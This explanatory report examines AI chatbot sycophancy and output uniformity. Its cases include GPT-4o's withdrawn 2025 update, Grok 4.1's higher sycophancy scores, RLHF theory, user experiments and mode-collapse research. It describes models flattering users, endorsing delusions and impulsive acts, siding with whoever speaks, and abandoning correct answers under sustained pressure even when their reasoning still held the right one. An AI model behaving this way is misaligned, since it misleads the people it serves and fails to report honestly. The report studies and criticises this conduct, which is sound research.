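Meta had tuned its experimental Maverick to win votes on a public website. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on votes from its own users, who rate ChatGPT's responses with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. In November, xAI released Grok 4.1, which ranked first on Arena and was roughly three times as sycophantic as Grok 4 on xAI's own test. Each company had described its new model as more likeable than the previous one and at least as intelligent.

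### Why preference training can favor agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause of sycophancy in preference data by testing which features of an answer predicted people's choices. Among answers similar in truthfulness and other qualities, people were more likely to prefer the one that better matched the user's beliefs. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

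A reward model trained on such choices may learn that agreement is good in itself. But the same data also rewards being right, so it isn't obvious which lesson will win when a chatbot trains against that reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the condition. They consider prompts in which the user has stated or implied something false, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that don't. When the training is light, their result comes to this:

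change in the share of agreeing answers ≈ s · p · (1 − p) · (R_agree − R_correct)

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the false belief. R_agree is the average reward for those answers, and R_correct is the average reward for answers that correct the user. The optimization strength, s, increases as developers relax the KL penalty. Since s, p and 1 − p are never negative, agreement increases only if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than corrections.

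Training increases agreement only slightly when the starting model nearly always corrects the user, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward 1 higher than every correction, and s is 1. The exact rule behind the approximation then multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7. A model that agreed with 20% of false beliefs before training will agree with about 40% afterwards, while one that agreed with 1% will agree with less than 3%.

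Heavier optimization gives more weight to the answers with the highest rewards, so a few very highly rewarded answers that agree with the user can push the chatbot towards agreement even if corrections get higher rewards on average.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to the people who made the comparisons. Only pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction can create the gap, and it depends on the log-odds of choosing agreement, averaged across those pairs, so a simple majority for agreement isn't enough. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so the reward model will on average favor correction.

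To measure how often the gap occurs, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Picking the highest-reward answer from several made a chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. The chatbot was also more sycophantic overall after PPO training.

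So preference training doesn't have to produce flattery, and on most of these prompts the reward discouraged it. The figures come from open reward models and answers written for the purpose, and may be quite different for a commercial chatbot.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to mark down a correction. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings from the people who wrote the prompts, whereas most contractors in a study like InstructGPT's rate answers to other people's prompts.

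### Five days in April

The GPT-4o update was one of a series that OpenAI had made to ChatGPT's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. OpenAI says it began the rollout on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day.

On April 25, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) put both claims in its headline, but also reported that OpenAI was publishing no new benchmark scores because improvements in "vibes", formatting and intuition are hard to quantify. That is a fair reason not to give a number for personality, but a weaker one for intelligence, since OpenAI routinely tests its models on mathematics and coding.

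The next day, the original version of The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) repeated OpenAI's short description of the changes. The model would save memories about users at better moments, do better in STEM subjects, and steer conversations more actively towards "productive results". By then Altman had also conceded that it "glazes too much" (slang for flattery) and promised a fix.

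Over the weekend, users posted examples. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes one in which a user told GPT-4o that they felt like both a god and a prophet. The chatbot called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged them. The writer Tim Urban gave it some chapters of a manuscript and reported feeling like Mark Twain. OpenAI later listed more serious effects, including validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

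Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day. Altman called the recent updates "too sycophant-y and annoying", though with "some very good parts". On Tuesday he announced that the rollback was complete for free users.

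OpenAI said on May 2 that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected users to find the change fairly subtle. That explanation seems inconsistent with a post from its chief executive claiming that the update made the model more intelligent.

### What the checks before launch showed

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and its May 2 account is unusually frank about the results. The table summarizes what OpenAI described:

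| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally looked good |
| Trial with a small share of users (A/B test) | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
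| Safety evaluations | Mainly malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No separate result given |
| Launch test for sycophancy | – | None existed |

The expert testers came closest to catching the problem, but they did not identify it as sycophancy because they were not testing for that. Some worried more about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but it had not made any of that work part of the launch process.

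The company had good numbers but also a vague unease about the model. It released the model because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had added a new training reward based on the same kind of ratings from ChatGPT. If users tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings should do well when OpenAI collects more of them. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the equivalent mistake would be to judge an over-optimized chatbot by the proxy score, which kept rising long after quality had begun to fall.

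Kelsey Piper, a Vox writer whom Nolan quotes, guessed at another reason before OpenAI published its account. Piper compared the episode to New Coke, the sweeter recipe that did well in Coca-Cola's taste tests in the 1980s and then failed with customers. Piper suggested that a flattering answer may win a side-by-side comparison, but that people come to hate flattery when every answer contains it. A vote on a single comparison can't measure that growing dislike or a loss of variety.

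### How much the thumbs-up signal explains

OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy is more tentative than the popular account, which is that training on likes made ChatGPT a flatterer. OpenAI called its findings an "early assessment" and named several changes in the update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but each "may have played a part" once they were combined. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift.

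An invented example shows how a useful signal could do this. A flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a plain one on the primary reward and 2 points higher on user feedback. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight and feedback has 20%, flattery lowers the total by 0.4 (−0.8 + 0.4), so training discourages it. If the weights are 60% and 40%, flattery raises the total by 0.2 (−0.6 + 0.8), so training encourages it. Only the weights have changed, and the feedback may still be very good at detecting answers that went wrong, which is what OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means.

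OpenAI published no experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from that data. Press accounts were often more certain. On April 30, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had given too much influence to immediate thumbs-up signals. The report had some basis, since OpenAI had already said that it put too much emphasis on short-term feedback, but it never reflected the hedges in OpenAI's longer explanation of May 2.

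The other possible cause is memory. OpenAI said that users' stored memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research makes a broad effect more plausible. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 users to test how models behave when they have some history with a person. User profiles like those a memory feature stores were associated with the largest increases in overly affirmative answers, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the added context had nothing to do with the user. The sample is small, and the result doesn't show how memory affected GPT-4o in April, but it suggests that testing a model on single questions without any user history would understate the sycophancy that regular users see.

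### The intelligence that nobody measured in public

Altman's post claimed that the update improved both intelligence and personality, and OpenAI withdrew it because of the personality changes. The public evidence for the intelligence claim consists of the post itself, the line about science and mathematics in OpenAI's description, and the later statement that offline evaluations, which included mathematics and coding, generally looked good. OpenAI gave no scores from before and after the update, so those good results could reflect an improvement, no change, or a decline small enough to accept.

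The update may well have included a real gain. The fresher data could have helped with recent facts, and a model can become better at algebra and more flattering in the same round of training. Even while apologizing, Altman insisted that parts of the update were very good. But outsiders had only a few days with the model before OpenAI rolled it back, so the claim was never properly tested, and the rollback removed any gain along with the flattery.

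As Nolan pointed out, OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, that the assistant should not flatter users or agree with them all the time. The update therefore made the model worse by OpenAI's own standard, even though the people in the trial rated it higher.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioral problems block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. That last promise matters most for public accounts, because in April OpenAI described its safety testing in detail only for big new launches, and a journalist who wanted to check Altman's claim had no such document to read.

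### Grok 4.1 and "general capability"

xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), published on November 17, describes a model designed to be perceptive, compelling to talk to and coherent in personality. xAI trained it for style, personality, helpfulness and alignment with the reinforcement-learning system it had built for Grok 4. These qualities have no answer key, so xAI used its most capable reasoning models as reward models to evaluate the new model's answers at a scale human raters could not match.

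That choice carries a known risk, since Bharadwaj and colleagues had found that language models acting as judges pick sycophantic answers much more often than people do. xAI's judges were newer and could reason at length, so they may have been less prone to this bias, but the announcement doesn't mention checking their preferences against people's.

Grok 4.1 did very well on the measures xAI chose. Between November 1 and 14, the company quietly gave early versions to a growing share of users and ran blind comparisons. Users preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous model 64.78% of the time, which would be a lead of about 106 points on Arena's scale. Very cheerful answers had beaten neutral ones on Arena at about the same rate. The two figures come from different users and questions, but they give some idea of how much a change of manner alone might raise a model's win rate.

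Under the heading "State-of-the-Art General Capability", xAI reported Grok 4.1's ranking on Arena. The reasoning version ranked first with a score of 1483, "a commanding margin of 31 points" over the best model from any other company. Grok 4 had ranked 33rd. By Arena's formula, a 31-point margin means Grok 4.1 should win about 54% of decisive votes against that model. The lead among voters is real, and the first sentence under the heading correctly describes the evidence as human preference, but the heading presents it as general capability.

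The second-place score gives another reason for doubt. It belonged to Grok 4.1 in its non-reasoning mode, which answers without intermediate steps. At 1465, it was above every rival's reasoning model, as xAI noted. It was also only 18 points below Grok 4.1's reasoning mode, which means voters would choose the reasoning mode about 53% of the time. Reasoning makes a large difference on hard mathematics and programming. Its small effect on Arena means that either it added little to this particular model or, more likely, most voters' questions didn't need it, as Scale AI had found with its own users.

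The Grok 4.1 announcement contained little about abilities that a test could check. It gave results for emotional intelligence and creative writing, both judged by language models, and showed how the old and new versions replied to a user who missed a cat. The old reply offered brief sympathy and asked for a favorite memory. The new one was a little over twice as long, mentioned the quiet spots where the cat used to sleep, and ended with a heart. Plenty of grieving people would prefer the second reply, and for them it is a better answer. But the comparison doesn't show whether Grok 4.1 can do anything else better than Grok 4.

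### What the model card added

xAI also promised that the new model was "fully retaining the razor-sharp intelligence and reliability of its predecessors". The announcement ends with a link to the model card, the technical document in which xAI reports safety tests. It does not mention sycophancy. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* set out what the card contained:

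| Lower is better | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning | Grok 4.1, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Deception, on the MASK benchmark | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The sycophancy rate, which The Decoder explains as agreeing with users who are clearly wrong, had risen to 2.7 times its old level in one mode and 3.3 times in the other. Deception changed much less. A model that endorses users' mistakes more often is less reliable when they are wrong, even if it is no less intelligent, so the claim of retained reliability was at best incomplete.

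The Decoder suggests that the push for emotional intelligence may have made Grok 4.1 more eager to please. Both the timing and the theory are consistent with that explanation. But the model card compares two finished products that differ in many ways, and only xAI could determine which part of the training was responsible.

The announcement's claim of fewer hallucinations can also be true. xAI tested the model, with web search and without reasoning, on real questions from users who wanted information and on 500 questions about people's lives, and measured the share of individual claims that contained errors. A person who asks when somebody was born hasn't suggested a wrong date, so the test gives a sycophantic model nothing to agree with. The hallucination and sycophancy comparisons also used different predecessors. For hallucinations, xAI compared Grok 4.1 with Grok 4 Fast, a quicker model,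 in its non-reasoning mode, while the card's sycophancy figures compared it with Grok 4. A reader who combined the two results might not notice the difference.

Journalists who read the model card could report the sycophancy that the announcement left out. The Decoder put it in the same headline as the high scores. Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* also gave both sets of numbers. It concluded from the Arena result only that Grok had apparently pleased users more than its competitors had, which is all the evidence supports, and noted that critics considered the ranking easy for large companies to game. Anyone who relied only on the announcement, or on a report that repeated its ranking, would have been told that Grok 4.1 was first in general capability and had no reason to suspect the sycophancy.

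A Gizmodo reporter also tried the model, first writing as a frightened 18-year-old who wanted to transition and had unsupportive parents. Grok was sympathetic and encouraging. When the reporter then wrote as the parents, Grok drew up a plan for talking the teenager out of it. ChatGPT 5.1 pushed back on the parents' message. Two prompts can't show how often Grok sides with whoever is speaking, and a fair adviser might reasonably say different things to each side of a family dispute. But a test that uses clearly wrong statements wouldn't detect this kind of agreement.

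### Do people want to be agreed with?

Users in the GPT-4o trial liked the model, but within days other users were complaining loudly about it. Two large experiments published in 2026 help explain how both could happen.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Across requests for advice, personal conflicts and descriptions of harmful acts, the models affirmed the user 49% more often than people did. One set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

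They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. People who received agreement became more convinced they were right, by 25% in the live chats and by more in the imagined cases. They also became less willing to apologize or make amends.

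Participants also rated the agreeing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the two experiments that bear most closely on chatbots they were 13% more likely to say they would come back. Performance trust, the belief that the system is capable, was one of two kinds of trust measured, and it was 6% to 8% higher for the agreeing chatbot. Individual users therefore made the mistake this report describes, judging a chatbot more capable because it took their side. Some described it as objective or fair.

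A friendly tone doesn't explain the result. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave half the participants a warm, humanlike reply and the other half a neutral, machinelike one. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply expressed endorsement or disapproval had a large effect. Statistical corrections for emojis and cheerfulness would therefore miss much of the problem, since a chatbot can agree with someone in a neutral tone.

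The experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval, though. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took neutral replies as quiet approval. So the experiments show that people prefer being told they are right to being told they are wrong, but not whether they want more flattery than chatbots already give them.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested that directly in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* and found that they don't. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, about things like investing, sharing money and forecasting the stock market. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

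The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Participants rated the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. The researchers suggest that current models may already give close to the amount of validation people like best.

Together, the experiments suggest that people rate some agreement higher than criticism, but that beyond a certain point more agreement puts them off. A reward model trained mostly on examples below that point could easily learn that more agreement is always better, as Gao and colleagues described for length, and the chatbot it trains would then flatter too much. That would fit what happened to GPT-4o, although the small trial in April evidently failed to detect the excess, perhaps because its users had not yet met the flattery often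 enough to tire of it.

Conlon and Schwardmann also question how much harm ordinary sycophancy does. In their experiment, the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, although 82.3% of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. It also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Its advice was slanted but still contained facts and counterarguments they had not considered. A sycophantic model can therefore be useful, as a long-winded one can. The two studies may give such different impressions because choosing a portfolio in an experiment is much less personal than deciding whether to apologize to a friend.

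### Is flattery growing?

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, a Stanford University study, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less remained.

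By that standard, 22 of the findings had expired and 17 had weakened. For example, models had largely stopped miscounting letters and inventing references. Eight findings still held, and three effects had become stronger than in the original papers. One of the three was that models praise something more when the user has said they like it.

In 2026, the Russian magazine TechInsider published Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer make up references, but flatter more and more"). The headline is accurate for the one finding but overstates the trend for sycophancy as a whole, because Queen and Zou classed six of their eleven findings on sycophancy and deception as expired. One of those six was that models abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it, which is probably the best-known form of sycophancy.

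Other evidence doesn't show a general rise either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which audited ChatGPT through its ordinary chat window, found ChatGPT-5 less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and less likely to reinforce delusions, though still far from free of either fault. It also found that one model accessed through OpenAI's API reversed its behavior within two months, so such comparisons can quickly go out of date. Cheng and colleagues' prevalence figures may also be out of date, since the models they tested included GPT-4o.

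These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A developer can easily test whether a model abandons the right answer to a factual question, and can train against it, because there is a right answer. There is no agreed standard for how much to praise a user's poem. It would make sense for the first kind of sycophancy to fade and the second to persist or grow, though no one has shown that this is the reason.

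Even the first kind may have faded less than short tests suggest. *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026) tested seven models, four of them commercial, using a language model to play a user who is wrong and won't give up. The simulated user adapted its arguments to the replies for up to 25 turns. All seven models gave way more often as the conversation went on, and emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with giving way.

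Huang could also read some of the models' written reasoning. It often still contained the correct position when the model conceded the point in its answer, so the model had not lost the knowledge. A conventional benchmark would have given it full marks, because each question is posed only once and correct answers are not challenged.

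## 2022 to 2026: Uniform style taken for polish, and the goblins in GPT-5

Tests that pose each question only once also miss uniformity. Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times for a short story, and each time it writes about a man called Elias who lives in a lighthouse, finds an old letter and forgives his brother. Any one of these stories might deserve a high mark, because the sentences are clean, the plot holds together and the ending is touching. A grader who reads only one of them can't tell that the other nine are nearly the same.

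Preference training can produce this result from a mild preference. Suppose the starting model uses ten plots equally often, and judges choose a lighthouse story over a story with any other plot 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the lighthouse story's reward is then higher by 1. The rule that DPO builds on multiplies each plot's starting share by exp(reward / β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If β is 0.25, the lighthouse plot gets about 55 times the weight of any other, and its share rises from 10% to 86%.

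The trained model would win about 68% of comparisons with the starting model. Judges do prefer its stories, but no one could tell from the win rate that the other nine plots now make up 14% of its output combined.

### What training does to variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared LLaMA-7B at different stages of training. They trained it to summarize Reddit posts, using data Stiennon and colleagues had collected for OpenAI. They trained one version only to imitate human summaries, and gave another the same training followed by RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The researchers measured how much the summaries varied in wording and meaning, and how often they contradicted one another.

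After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much less varied in wording and meaning, though the measure of contradictions showed no real difference. Some of this loss may be harmless, since 16 summaries of one post should have much the same content. The researchers also found a smaller loss across different posts, which is harder to excuse because the model had different things to summarize. When they used the reward model only to pick the best of 16 summaries from the imitation-trained version, the chosen summaries were at least as varied across posts as that version's own, so the reward model's preferences can't fully explain the loss.

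RLHF also improved the quality of the summaries. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred them to summaries from the imitation-trained version, even on news articles, which neither version had trained on. Kirk and colleagues hoped that a stronger KL penalty would trade some quality for variety, but it made the summaries both worse and less varied. That counts against the common view that the penalty preserves variety. In early tests on general instructions, they found no meaningful difference in variety between the two training methods. They suspect that their measures don't work well on long answers, so the experiment, though good evidence about short summaries, is weak evidence about chatbots.

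Another explanation starts with the people who make the comparisons. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that they have a "typicality bias". As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes it, people tend to favor answers that an untuned model considers more likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If this adds α times the logarithm of an answer's starting probability to its reward, the rule that DPO builds on gives, for answers of equal quality:

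new share ∝ (old share)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose one plot makes up 40% of the starting model's stories and six others make up 10% each. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3, and the common plot's share rises to 91% even though its stories are no better than the others. Collecting more preference data wouldn't help, because the reward model would be measuring a preference that people really have.

The model may still be able to produce the other plots, though. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which needs no retraining. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. If this restores variety, training has changed the model's default behavior more than its abilities.

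Researchers still disagree about the main cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced the pattern of stories about Elias and the lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A model can pick up such a pattern by copying examples, without any preference for lighthouses. Other studies cited in the same review point to chat templates, the standard markers placed around each message, or to DPO. In the DPO study, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions each got answers that all meant the same thing after training. That is weak evidence of a fault, because a model that can answer a factual question correctly should give that answer every time.

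*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites evidence that every stage of post-training reduces variety, including the stage where models imitate examples. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that imitation can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished texts, and reports that imitation and reward-based training affect the two differently.

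### A diagnosis that had to be withdrawn

One of the best-known accounts of this problem attributed it to the wrong kind of training. In November 2022, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described odd behavior in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that many people took to be the model described in the InstructGPT paper. The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF".

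The model kept answering the question "are bugs real?" by saying that there was no one answer and that individuals had to decide for themselves. When the author changed words partway through a reply, the model usually returned to the same ending. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while the original GPT-3 spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

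The author then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had hinted at this in its InstructGPT announcement that January, with a side note that the models available to customers used a "similar but slightly different training method". In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the author recalled discussing the model's behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting, and apologized for helping to spread the mistake.

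OpenAI later explained that text-davinci-002 had learned by imitating human-written answers and model answers that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. Human ratings had therefore influenced which examples it learned from, but it had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Commenters on the correction pointed out that some of those examples might have come from models trained with RLHF, in which case text-davinci-002 could have copied their habits. The observations were still valid, but they no longer supported the original title's claim.

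Another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model did not strongly favor 97, and across four prompts the untuned model's output was not consistently more varied. One commenter said that text-davinci-003's poems were far narrower than its predecessor's, and that counting the options for the next word could miss this. For example, a model might have many ways to continue each sentence and still end every story with a wedding.

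Both posts compared finished products whose training differed in ways outsiders didn't know. A year later, Kirk and colleagues ran an experiment better suited to finding a cause, because they controlled the training and could compare the model before and after a single stage.

### Stories that are better one at a time

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) measured the quality of individual stories and how similar the stories were to each other. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone. A second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Then 600 other people each rated six stories, without first learning whether the writers had used AI.

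"Usefulness" in the table covers how well a story suited its audience and whether it could become a published book. Similarity runs from 0 to 100 and compares each story with the average of the others in its group:

| Change from writers working alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, as rated by readers | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, as rated by readers | +3.7% | +9.0% |
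| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more novel, although these stories were more similar to one another. Both results can be correct because each reader saw only six stories.

The rise in similarity equals about a tenth of the range among stories by people working alone, whose scores spanned only 8.1 points on a 100-point scale. The gains in quality went mainly to people who had scored low on an earlier creativity test. With up to five ideas, ratings of how well they wrote rose by as much as 26.6%, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the AI but readers as a group get a narrower range of stories.

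The experiment doesn't show that preference training caused the similarity. Any source of ideas that many writers share could have a similar effect, and the researchers didn't test an untuned model.

### The same metaphor from many models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching between different companies' chatbots often wouldn't give people variety, because the chatbots have similar habits. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations and tested more than 70 models on 100 of those requests, with 50 answers per model to each. They measured how similar the answers were with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, on a scale where 1 means the same.

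When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave identical replies when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. In the best-known example, the researchers plotted 25 models' answers to "Write a metaphor about time" and saw two groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

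Jiang and colleagues also looked for a possible cause in reward models. They collected 31,250 human judgments, 25 for each item, and compared them with scores from reward models and LLM judges. The scores matched people's ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to favor one of several equally good answers. However, removing the best and worst answers from a comparison lowers the correlation for almost any judge, because there is less difference to detect. The researchers did not try to establish what caused the similarity between models.

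In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argued that the original study had not established its main claim. Its only point of comparison was pairs of answers to different requests, which have almost nothing in common. Two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief:

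| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 20% to 32% |
| Same request, original study | 61.2% |

The original figure is still two to three times as high as the fairer comparison, so part of the effect remains. In one version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are not a matched baseline.

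The time example also needed correcting. Schaeffer and colleagues examined answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them and found that 90.2% compared time to a river and only 3.3% to weaving, with many rarer comparisons making up the rest. The answers to this request were even more concentrated on one idea than the original description suggested. But time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity.

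Nobody knows how often people today would choose the river, because neither team has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

When the researchers told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the new prompts may have changed the wording more than the underlying ideas.

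### Poems preferred to Shakespeare's

In November 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh published a study in which readers preferred ChatGPT's poems to those of famous poets. They took five poems by each of ten poets, including Shakespeare, Whitman and Plath, and asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for five more in the style of each. They used the first five it wrote, whatever their quality. In one experiment, 1,634 people tried to tell ChatGPT's poems from the poets' and did slightly worse than chance.

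In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and originality. According to Nature Asia, people who believed an AI had written a poem rated it lower, whether or not one had. People who were not told who wrote the poems gave the AI's poems higher ratings, so enthusiasm for AI can't explain the preference.

The publisher's press release, *AI-generated poetry preferred to human-written verse*, included the possible explanation that readers had mistaken the complexity of the human poems for incoherence. The Washington Post ran a bolder headline, "ChatGPT is a poet. A new study shows people prefer its verses". Tangermann wrote "Suck it, Shakespeare" at the start of *To AI or not to AI*, an article for Futurism.

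In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, read all the poems together and excluded one that copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49, 42 consisted of four-line stanzas, and nearly all used one of two simple rhyme schemes. A short rule based on form and rhyme correctly identified about 88% of both the AI's poems and the human ones, while the readers had done worse than chance with the same poems.

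An imitation of a poet can also be checked against that poet's work, however pleasant it sounds. ChatGPT's imitations were agreeable verse but mostly failed this check. All five Whitman imitations rhymed, although Whitman is famous for free verse. Davis found that ChatGPT matched a poet's characteristic form only for Shakespeare, whose sonnets have a fixed pattern.

Davis accepts that preferring the easier poems may be reasonable. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and the human poems were often difficult. Readers might have preferred human poems by more popular writers, such as Longfellow or Frost. The study therefore supports a claim about what casual readers enjoy, but not the claim that ChatGPT writes better poetry than Shakespeare.

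Language models that grade creative writing may also favor the same familiar plots and phrases as the models they grade, because both have often been trained on similar text and preferences. The leaderboard xAI used to promote Grok 4.1 relies on such judges.

Chatbots may still have become much better writers since GPT-3.5. A convincing test would ask each model for many stories on the same theme and compare them with stories of similar length by as many different people. Readers would rate the stories individually, and other readers would count the different plots in each set. When a model imitates a poet, people who know that poet's work could try to name the poet. Improvement on these measures would establish a gain that a single preference score can't.

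### Where the goblins came from

A uniform style can also take the form of one odd word that keeps recurring. In November 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1 as a smarter, more conversational ChatGPT that was warmer by default and often playful. Users soon complained that it was strangely overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check.

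OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on April 29, 2026, reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not consider this especially alarming. A large percentage increase in a rare word can still leave it rare, but the account doesn't give the underlying frequency.

Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4 in early 2026, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, including "Nerdy", whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its responses used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did.

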